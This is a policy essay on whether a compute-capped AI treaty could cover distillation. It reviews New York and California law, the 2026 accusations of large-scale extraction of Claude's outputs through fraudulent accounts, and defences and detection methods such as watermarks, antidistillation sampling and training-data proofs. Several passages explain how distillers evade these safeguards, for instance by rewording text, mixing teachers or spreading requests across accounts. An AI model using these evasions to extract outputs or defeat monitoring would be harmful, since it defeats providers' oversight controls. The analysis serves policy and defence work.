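New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer has a clause on distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as tracking California's. New York thus seems to have dropped the clause to match California's law, not because it had proved unworkable in practice. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

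The threshold is still 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Case A's total is about 1/35 of the threshold. It excludes the teacher's training because the distiller modifies the base model, not the teacher. The computing used to generate the answers might count as part of the fine-tuning, but it would add almost nothing.

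California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to CalMatters' record of *SB 53* (2025), and is now in force. If New York's definition follows California's, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count towards the threshold in New York, and Case A again falls far below it.

Under both laws, a developer's status also depends on how much compute it used. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. New York's definition is nearly identical. Suppose a distiller fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The resulting model is over the threshold, but the distiller probably isn't a frontier developer and so has no duties.

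California could still add a clause on distillation. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. For now, the state encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

### Two withdrawn federal rules

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Case A would have been far below it under any method of counting.

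The January 2025 export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export the weights of closed models "trained on more than 10^26 computation operations", in the words of Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Case A's student would again have fallen far below the threshold.

The rule's exceptions are more relevant to a treaty. BIS required no licence for open-weight models and wrote that "this rule imposes no new restrictions" on access through APIs. A foreign company could therefore need a licence to receive a teacher's weights but none to collect its answers. Buyers in most countries could also get limited quantities of advanced chips if the exporter notified BIS. BIS set those quantities well below what is needed to train the most advanced models, but Case A needs only 16 H100s for about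 a day.

Federal Register (2025) records link the US AI Diffusion Rule to a planned rescission, and the AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

### Adding compute or inheriting coverage

The last column of the table shows what would happen to Case A if drafters kept each law's wording but lowered its compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP.

| Wording | Status in October 2026 | Case A under the actual threshold | Case A with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP |
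|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Non-binding, but the Commission applies them | Below 10^25 FLOP | Over, but only because of the base model |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Repealed | Teacher too small and student too cheap | Covered only if drafters also cut the cost thresholds |
| RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Below 10^26 operations | Over, but only because of the base model |
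| SB 53 | In force | Below 10^26 operations | Probably the same as in New York |
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | Below 10^26 operations | Depends on whether the base model counts |
| Export rule | Defunct | Below 10^26 operations | Depends on whether the base model counts |

Adding compute spares drafters from having to define distillation, because any computation that contributes to the student counts, whatever the method. A distiller can still exploit the exceptions, for instance by publishing the data or starting again with new weights. In Case A, the teacher's answers take so little compute that adding it changes nothing.

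When a student model inherits coverage from its teacher, the student's own training compute matters only for the small-model exemption. Coverage otherwise depends on how the law defines the relationship between the two models, so a distiller has reason to choose a method or a teacher that falls outside that definition.

To cover Case A, drafters would do better to start with New York's 2025 clause and make at least four changes:

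- Replace "supervised learning technique" with any training that uses a covered model's text, probabilities or judgements.
- Drop the requirement that the teacher be larger than the student.
- Set the exemption for small students in FLOP instead of dollars, and include the compute of any base model.
- Let coverage pass from a student to the models it teaches.

A treaty could also adopt the EU guidelines' rule that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". This would correct the definition in Miotti's draft treaty, which mentions only 32-bit operations.

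### From a reporting duty to a prohibition

A reporting law can cover too many models at first and correct the mistakes later. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but must supply the evidence. If student models inherit coverage from their teachers, a similar procedure could make the rule fairer, because the developer of a harmless student could show that the model had learned little from its teacher.

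But under a prohibition, the developer could not legally train the student to get that evidence. A treaty might allow the training under supervision and require the developer to delete the student if it did too well in tests. That seems workable for a run as short as Case A's, but inspectors would have to attend many more runs than under MIRI's draft.

Small errors in the compute figure would also matter more under a treaty limit. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. If a developer reported 9 × 10^23 FLOP for the student in Case B, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^23 to 1.17 × 10^24. That precision is enough to decide who should file a report, but not whether a run is legal under a limit of 10^24. A treaty would need more precise records or a safety margin below the limit.

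Exemptions based on who the developer is would be harder to justify. New York exempts academic research at the state's colleges and universities, and both states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These limits make sense if the aim is to spare small organisations paperwork, but a student model is equally capable whether a university or a large company trained it. A ban would therefore have to cover thousands of distillers that current laws do not.

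Vague wording is also riskier in a treaty than in a state law. If a New York company disputed what "similar or equivalent capabilities" meant, a court could settle the question for everyone in the state. Treaty members might each interpret the phrase for themselves, and a government that wanted its companies to keep distilling could choose a narrow reading. An international body would need the final say on its meaning, as the CTB has over many technical rules in MIRI's draft.

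The penalties would have to change too. The amended RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which may be enough to make a large company publish a report. But someone who has made a prohibited student model can copy its weights in minutes, so a treaty would have to require governments to stop the training and destroy every copy they could find.

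## Can access to a teacher's outputs be restricted?

Restrictions on access can work only for closed models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even for closed models, they can work only partly. A developer can hide some of its model's outputs, check who its customers are and refuse suspicious requests, but determined distillers still collect large amounts of text from closed models if recent American accusations against Chinese AI companies are right. Existing law and the bills before Congress deal with distillation that the teacher's owner has not allowed, but a treaty on compute would also have to cover distillation that the owner allows or carries out.

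### Open-weight teachers

A distiller who has downloaded a teacher's weights needs no account, and no company sees the requests. The weights also provide the teacher's full logits, so the distiller can use any method of distillation. In Case A, the invented example of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 answers from a large teacher, generating the answers takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about five hours at full theoretical speed, although text generation is usually much slower.

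At least two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are already above the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. Distillers also use smaller open-weight models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) lists the models that the three American agencies believe the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled. Most are closed, but the list includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had released that model for anyone to download, so no identity check could have kept Moonshot from using it.

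A student of a closed model can be released with open weights and become a teacher itself. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. If so, anyone can now train a model on K3's outputs to give it some of Fable 5's abilities, without contacting Anthropic. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis that found abilities spreading this way among Chinese developers, through open-weight releases and published techniques. Sanctions on particular companies can't easily stop this spread.

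Restricting closed models therefore protects only the abilities that open-weight models still lack. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, estimates that America leads other countries by six to twelve months. If the best open-weight models are about that far behind the best closed models, restrictions today protect an ability for about a year at most.

Restrictions on access to a teacher's outputs could matter for longer under a treaty. Once the treaty stopped large training runs, developers of open-weight models could no longer catch up by training bigger models, and distillation would be one of the few ways left to do so. The restrictions would have to be in place before the treaty took effect, because if a developer released a model's weights in the meantime, others could keep using that model as a teacher indefinitely.

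### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a letter to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on abilities developed by OpenAI and other American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said that it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways round its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. These observations concern access, and don't establish what DeepSeek's models learned.

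Google made a similar complaint in the same month, claiming that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). It blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

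The table below shows how little computation it would take to train on this much text if each exchange produced one answer of 5,000 tokens, as in Case A, and the distiller trained a 32-billion-parameter student once on all the answers. The real exchanges may have been much shorter or longer.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, if 5,000 per exchange | Student compute |
|---|---|---|---|
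| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 750 million | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 17 billion | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 65 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

Only the MiniMax run would exceed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Anthropic argues that distillation at this scale needs advanced chips, so export controls on chips also limit it. That may be true of reinforcement learning, which Anthropic mentions as one use of the material, or of pre-training a new student. The argument is weak for fine-tuning, because sixteen H100s could complete even the MiniMax run in about nine days at full theoretical speed.

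The campaigns also used more than one of the methods described earlier. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning and grade answers against set criteria. MiniMax mainly sought outputs on programming and the use of software tools.

The 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies claim that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The 4 billion tokens in Case A are therefore a realistic amount.

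The agencies also make the strongest claim about results. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and believe it considerably reduces the time and money needed to train a frontier model.

### Did distillation produce the capability?

The published evidence is much stronger on who collected the text than on what they gained from it. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. But a company can collect a lot of text and gain little from it, particularly if the text resembles its model's existing training data.

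The advisory's list of DeepSeek's teachers doesn't separate the original R1 and V3 from later versions. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. GPT-5 could therefore have helped only with later versions.

Anthropic's best evidence concerns MiniMax, because it detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, a strong sign that it wanted to copy that model's abilities into its own. Measuring how much MiniMax gained would require training the same base model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results, which MiniMax could do but Anthropic could not.

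Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek, the company with by far the fewest exchanges, makes some of China's most powerful models. He suggests that its distillation may have been on the scale of ordinary industry practice, and asks whether distillation substantially advances near-frontier models or mainly helps smaller ones. He recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate this before Congress adopts stronger measures.

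His comparison is useful but doesn't show that DeepSeek gained little. Anthropic counted only exchanges with Claude, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well. A small number of examples can also have a large effect, as the *s1* experiment showed with 1,000.

*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recommends sanctions, but concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. It also notes that the debate, then in its first months, had rested on disclosures by the companies that the distillers had targeted. These companies compete with the accused, and Anthropic has long supported the export controls that it says the evidence justifies. This is a reason to want independent measurements, though it does not make the accusations false.

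American officials disagree about how much distillation can help a rival. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation in a memo of 23 April. But he also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China can "never get ahead" this way, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. Harrigan fears that China can get ahead by following the United States for 5 to 10% of the cost, then using the savings to overtake it, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

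Controlled experiments by DeepSeek and the Qwen team show that distillation can improve a model a great deal with very little compute. Judging by the accusations, companies probably also distill closed models on a large scale without the owners' permission. The accusations don't establish what share of any Chinese model's ability came from an American one.

### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. In the translation given by National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. The spokesperson also accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show those companies extensively distil Chinese models. The ministry threatened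 countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but offered talks. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

Good evidence supports part of the counter-claim. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its student on answers from the Chinese model QwQ-32B and used Qwen3-8B as a teacher. American companies also distil one another's models. Sokhansanj quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

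But Alibaba had published the weights of the Qwen models for others to use, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In its statement, the ministry calls such geographic restrictions unfair but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

Whether a teacher's owner has agreed to the distillation matters a lot to a company that wants to protect its business. It matters much less under a compute cap, because the student learns just as much either way. A treaty would have to treat the American use of Qwen models and the alleged Chinese use of Claude alike if the teachers had been trained with the same amount of compute.

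### Defences and what they cost honest users

Distillers generally get round access limits by concealing who they are and spreading their requests over many accounts. Developers respond by making each answer less useful for training or by trying to identify the people behind the requests.

*Hiding logits and reasoning traces.* An API that returns only final answers limits distillers to methods that need only text. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities from closed models. But distillers can still train on-policy without them, as Hong and colleagues showed in tests with a text-only judge. Hiding this information also prevents honest customers from checking the steps behind an answer and researchers from measuring the model's confidence in it.

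*Checking identities.* Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. Many honest users in these groups have little money and few documents to prove who they are. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies generally have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

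*Monitoring usage.* Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts that focus on a few valuable abilities and are coordinated across many accounts. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for customers who use far more than their subscription suggests. Some honest businesses have similar usage patterns, such as a company that sends thousands of nearly identical prompts every day to have a model sort its customer complaints.

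Even an accurate detector could flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber distillers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95% of the distillers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,800 distillers' accounts and about 99,800 honest ones, so four out of five flagged accounts would be honest. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, about 30% of flagged accounts would still be honest.

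Monitoring is also less effective against small collections of outputs. The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 690 exchanges per account, which is not much for a heavy user, and Anthropic found them mostly through links between accounts. A single account could collect 1,000 examples, the number used in *s1*, within ordinary use.

*Altering the answers.* The agencies advise companies to change their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the text teaches a student less. A method from 2025, antidistillation sampling, does this by changing the probabilities from which the teacher draws each token:

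New probability of token i ∝ p_i × exp(λ × s_i)

Here p_i is the teacher's original probability for token i, λ sets the strength of the change, and s_i estimates how much training on token i would harm a student. The developer can't see the real student, so it estimates s_i using a small stand-in model. It works out which change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at, say, mathematics. If a small change in that direction makes a token more likely, training on that token would push the parameters the same way, so the token gets a high s_i.

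The next table gives an invented example in which the teacher is choosing among three possible next steps in a solution. One step is wrong and the other two are right, but one of the right steps would teach a student more than the other.

| Next step | s_i | No change (λ = 0) | Mild (λ = 0.5) | Strong (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, teaches a student a lot | −1 | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| Right, misleads a student slightly | +1 | 45% | 63% | 69% |
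| Wrong | +2 | 5% | 12% | 21% |

A mild change mostly moves probability from one right step to another, which makes little difference to the customer. But it also more than doubles the chance of a wrong step, and the strong change quadruples it. The developer has to choose λ so that students learn noticeably less while the answers stay good enough to sell. The developer has more room to do this when a task has several good answers, as most writing does, than when only one answer is right.

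The method also takes extra computation, because the stand-in processes every token twice. A 3-billion-parameter stand-in adds about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, which is about 16% more inference compute for a teacher with 37 billion active parameters. The protection may be weaker if the real student differs much from the stand-in.

Anthropic is developing safeguards of this general kind and wants them to leave legitimate customers unaffected, but its description of them includes no measurements. Giving altered answers only to suspicious accounts, as the agencies recommend, would spare most customers. But customers wrongly flagged as suspicious would be worse off than if the provider had refused their requests, because they would unknowingly rely on worse answers.

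| Defence | What the distiller loses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding logits and reasoning traces | The most informative training signals | Harder to check answers or do research |
| Identity checks | Easy access to accounts | Delay and loss of privacy; some people can't qualify |
| Usage monitoring | The ability to collect a lot of text unnoticed | Providers analyse prompts and may block heavy users |
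| Altered answers | Some of the value of each answer | More errors, possibly without warning |

All of these defences work better if companies share what they observe, since a distiller blocked by one provider can move to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do so, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites reporting that they share little because they don't know how much American competition law permits. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress was considering a longer extension.

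### Why existing law fits poorly

American law offers a company several ways to act against a distiller, but none was designed for distillation. Tiwari, a law student, concludes in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that distillation is "not obviously illegal".

Copyright requires a human author, so a distiller who copies a model's answers is usually copying text that nobody owns. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Copyright can protect the model's software, but a distiller never sees it.

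Trade secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, but a model's answers go to anyone with an account. The most helpful precedent for AI companies is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that using a bot to collect more quotes than would be feasible by hand could be improper. Distillers also collect far more of a model's answers than a normal customer would.

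Tiwari and Sokhansanj disagree about how much this precedent helps. Tiwari thinks it could help because the court treated the scale of the collection as part of the wrong, but accepts that the court would have to go further to cover a paying customer who has permission to send queries. Sokhansanj thinks the case marks the outer limit of such claims, since it concerned a private database and copied software code.

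Contract law is the most direct tool, because the big providers' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. But the terms bind only people who accepted them, so someone who buys a collection of outputs from a data broker may not have broken any contract.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A customer with a valid account has authorised access, and under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking the terms of service usually doesn't end that authorisation. The law fits better when a provider has cut someone off and they return under a false identity, which is why Sokhansanj considers it the most promising basis for legal action. He would rather have the government pursue fraudulent access than give AI companies new property rights in what their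 models write, which could also harm legitimate open-weight developers.

All of these laws protect somebody's property, contract or computer system. If the owner of a large teacher agrees to the distillation, nobody has a claim under them, however capable the student is.

### The bills before Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to send an amended version to the full House. The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Tiwari, writing after the September advisory, lists this bill and the BLADE Act, a Senate bill introduced in August, as still in committee.

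As introduced, the House bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks", and the State Department would publish a list of these entities. Officials would then consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and the President could freeze their property in the United States. Bessent has already said that sanctions and Entity List designations are possible, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

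The bill defines an extraction attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The distiller must also have got round access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the requests.

The part of this definition that covers training of any kind would be useful to treaty drafters. New York's repealed clause was weaker because it applied only to supervised learning and only to students smaller than their teachers. This definition would also cover a distiller who used a closed model as a judge during reinforcement learning.

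The bill applies only if the teacher is a closed model with an American owner and the attacker is foreign. Tiwari objects that an American company could quietly distil another American company's model without falling under either bill. The House bill also expressly excludes training that the owner has authorised.

A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. Johnson reports that Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides proposed it in October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing around open-weight models. Sokhansanj notes that Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating such models. The definition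 will therefore probably depend on permission again.

### What a treaty would have to change

A treaty with a compute cap would instead need to test whether each teacher's training exceeded the limit, regardless of the owner's consent. A drafter could keep the House bill's description of the purpose and delete the conditions about access, nationality and authorisation. The rule would still need the minimum quantities and the exemption for small students discussed earlier, or it would also cover a company that distils a model to sort complaints.

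The hardest case is a developer that distils its own model. It already has the weights, logits and full reasoning traces and doesn't need an account, so none of the defences against outside distillers would affect it. Anthropic observes that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. Qwen3-4B was made this way, and it fits under MIRI's limit although its likely teachers don't.

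To cover these developers, a treaty would have to restrict what they do inside their own data centres. It could forbid them to train any model on the outputs of a teacher above the limit, and require them to record what each large model writes and where the text goes. Keeping these records would be a heavy burden, because developers also use large models to filter data, test other models and write ordinary software. The records would help only if inspectors could check them against the student models that the developers train.

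A treaty would also have to make voluntary defences mandatory. A provider has a commercial reason to stop a rival from copying its model, but much less reason to refuse a partner who pays well for the same answers. If even one member country let its companies sell access without checks, distillers would go there. The rules would therefore have to cover every company that offers access to a model above the limit, including cloud platforms and resellers. They would also have to apply to customers in member countries, whereas the optional API ban in MIRI's notes applies only to non-members. NIST's standards could supply some of the technical detail.

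A limit on how much text each customer may receive would be easy to write, but it would also restrict ordinary customers. Case A uses 4 billion tokens. A company with 1,000 employees who each receive 20,000 tokens a day would use 5 billion in a year of 250 working days. A yearly limit low enough to stop Case A would also stop that company, while one high enough for larger companies would allow many distillations of Case A's size. Providers would therefore have to judge what customers were doing with the text, and would make mistakes like those in the detector example.

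Enforcement would depend on evidence that both sides trusted. Anthropic's attributions rely on customer records that outsiders can't examine, and China rejected the American agencies' conclusions within a day. A treaty body would need access to both American and Chinese providers' records. American companies might refuse to let Chinese officials see their customers' data, so the body might have to use staff from other countries or report only its findings.

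Equal rules would answer China's complaint about double standards, but both countries would have to make concessions. Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights of models above the limit, which the Commerce Ministry presents as a benefit to the rest of the world. American companies would have to stop distilling their largest models into the cheaper ones that many of their customers use.

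## Could inspectors tell that a model was distilled?

Inspectors could often tell that a model was distilled if they had the student's training data and complete records of the teacher's output. With only the finished model, they could get strong evidence mainly when the teacher's text carried a hidden watermark and the distiller had not reworded that text. Other tests of finished models are wrong too often to prove a violation. Activity in a data centre looks much the same whether a teacher is generating training data or answering customers.

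### Tracing a student to its teacher

Student models pick up some of their teachers' writing habits. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students, each on text from one of five teachers, and tried to identify the teacher. Comparing the wording of student and teacher was almost useless. Typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

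Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of the same model. For each possible teacher, they calculated:

Score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on the same text

Suppose a student has a loss of 0.50 on Llama's text and 0.60 on R1's, and the earlier version had losses of 0.55 and 0.90. The student improved by only 0.05 on Llama's text but by 0.30 on R1's, which suggests that R1 was its teacher. An inspector who looked only at the student's losses would suspect Llama instead, because the loss on Llama's text is lower.

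This method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers trained. It also identified R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven existing models trained on R1's text.

An inspector would also have to decide whether there was a teacher at all, which is harder. Rawat and colleagues tested this by sometimes removing the true teacher from the list. A simple threshold gave the right yes-or-no answer 82.9% of the time when they had set it using other students of the same teachers, but only 60.5% of the time when the teacher was unfamiliar. A stricter test, which required two sets of prompts to agree, pointed to a wrong teacher in none of 19 cases with familiar teachers and in 5 of 19 with unfamiliar ones.

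The method needs the student's probabilities for text it didn't write. A treaty could oblige a developer to provide these probabilities. The method also needs a suitable earlier version of the student and the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero.

Rawat and colleagues assume that each student had at most one teacher, and did not test text that a second model had reworded. Wadhwa and colleagues also list multiple teachers as an unsolved problem. Existing models have often learned from one another, which makes the results hard to interpret. For gpt-oss-120b, the method ranked R1 and the Chinese model QwQ highest as possible teachers, but all three may have learned from OpenAI's o1.

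The method also raised the possibility that R1 itself had learned from o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped to fund the study, so China would probably want someone else to repeat it.

The test doesn't show how much teacher text a student used. In one experiment, the right teacher ranked first after just 32 training examples, or at most about 65,000 tokens. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence to enforce a rule that exempts small quantities, such as anything below 100 million tokens.

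Another approach is to train comparison models, some with the teacher's reasoning and some without, and check which group the suspect resembles. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, detected every distilled model this way at a significance level of 2%, but their preliminary study covered only one teacher and one family of students. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, used a method that needs only the student's weights and access to the teacher's API, but they tested it on image models.

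### Fingerprints in the teacher's text

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking all the teacher's output. In a common scheme, a secret key and the previous few tokens determine a "green list" of possible next tokens, and the owner makes the teacher slightly more likely to pick green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens. A student trained on the text picks up a weaker version of the same bias towards green tokens.

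Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give an upper limit on the chance that an unrelated model would produce so many green tokens:

p = exp(−2 × n × (g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of tokens tested, g is the share that are green, and γ is the share expected without a watermark. Suppose γ is 50%. If 52% of 10,000 tokens from a suspect model are green, p is about 0.0003. If only 51% are green, p is 0.14, which is too high to show that the watermark is present. With 40,000 tokens, 51% would again give 0.0003, so inspectors can make up for a faint watermark by collecting more text.

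Xu and colleagues strengthened the signal by using a stand-in model to estimate which green tokens a student was likely to learn, and favouring those. With the teacher equally accurate in mathematics, p fell from 0.09 under the ordinary scheme to 0.01. Inspectors who used 0.01 as their threshold would still accuse about one innocent model in 100.

The largest test is by researchers at Meta. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained 1,200 students for each watermark setting on mathematics solutions from a watermarked teacher. Their detector works in four steps:

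1. The suspect model answers a set of questions.
2. The inspector calculates how training on those answers would change the parameters of a separate model.
3. The inspector does the same with text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys.
4. After removing changes common to all models, the inspector checks which key's text has the most similar effect to the suspect's answers.

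If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. At that false-positive rate, the detector caught 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older method that counts tokens caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the students that the new detector missed had failed to learn the task.

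Rewording the teacher's text can defeat the detector and takes relatively little compute. Chang and colleagues had another model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before training. At a lenient 5% false-positive rate, mild rewriting made little difference, but after moderate rewriting the detector caught at most 33% of students. These students scored above 77% in mathematics, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the original text. In Case A, the earlier example of fine-tuning on a large teacher's answers, rewording all 4 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, a sixth of the compute for training the student.

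Inspectors with more access could detect some of these cases. With the student model's weights and the reworded text, an existing test detected 87% to 100% of students after moderate rewriting, at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 33% to 55% after aggressive rewriting.

Mixing several teachers would also weaken the evidence. With the harder watermark setting, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark. A distiller who took equal amounts of text from ten teachers with different watermark keys might therefore avoid detection of any of the ten watermarks. The minimum share of watermarked text needed for detection depends on the method and the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports strong evidence (p = 10^−5) with no more than 5% of the data watermarked, though under different test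 conditions.

Watermarks help inspectors only if the teacher's owner applies them. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. But someone who runs an open-weight teacher can leave the watermark out, and so can a developer who distils its own model. A treaty body would also need the owner to deposit its key in advance, because an owner who could try 1,000 keys after seeing the suspect's text would probably find one that seemed to match.

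### Proving which data a developer used

A developer could instead prove what data a model was trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any method for doing this a proof of training data. In the basic approach, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and records the data used between them. An inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

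Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which makes it harder to invent a matching record later. The inspector also checks whether the model predicts the declared data unusually well just after training on them, since models briefly overfit to their most recent training data.

The developer doesn't have to publish its data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers first hand over only hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors could later examine the data itself on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

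For a large run, inspectors would repeat only a sample of the training. If a developer divides its training record into 100 segments and falsifies five, checking ten at random gives a 42% chance of finding at least one false segment, and checking 20 gives 68%. These figures assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Case A is small enough that inspectors could repeat all of its training in one to three days on 16 H100s at normal speeds.

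But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that researchers have done few experimental tests of such methods. A dishonest developer might join records from different runs, or write code that looks like training but overwrites the weights with values prepared earlier. On-policy distillation is especially hard to verify, because the student writes new text throughout training and the developer can't commit to a random order for data that don't exist yet. Inspectors would also have to check how the developer generated the data.

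A developer could also distil a model in secret, then declare the finished student's weights as the starting point for an innocent run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar point about models that already contain private data. If the developer claims to have started from a public model, inspectors can compare the starting weights with the published ones. Otherwise, they need a training record that goes back to the random weights at the start of pre-training.

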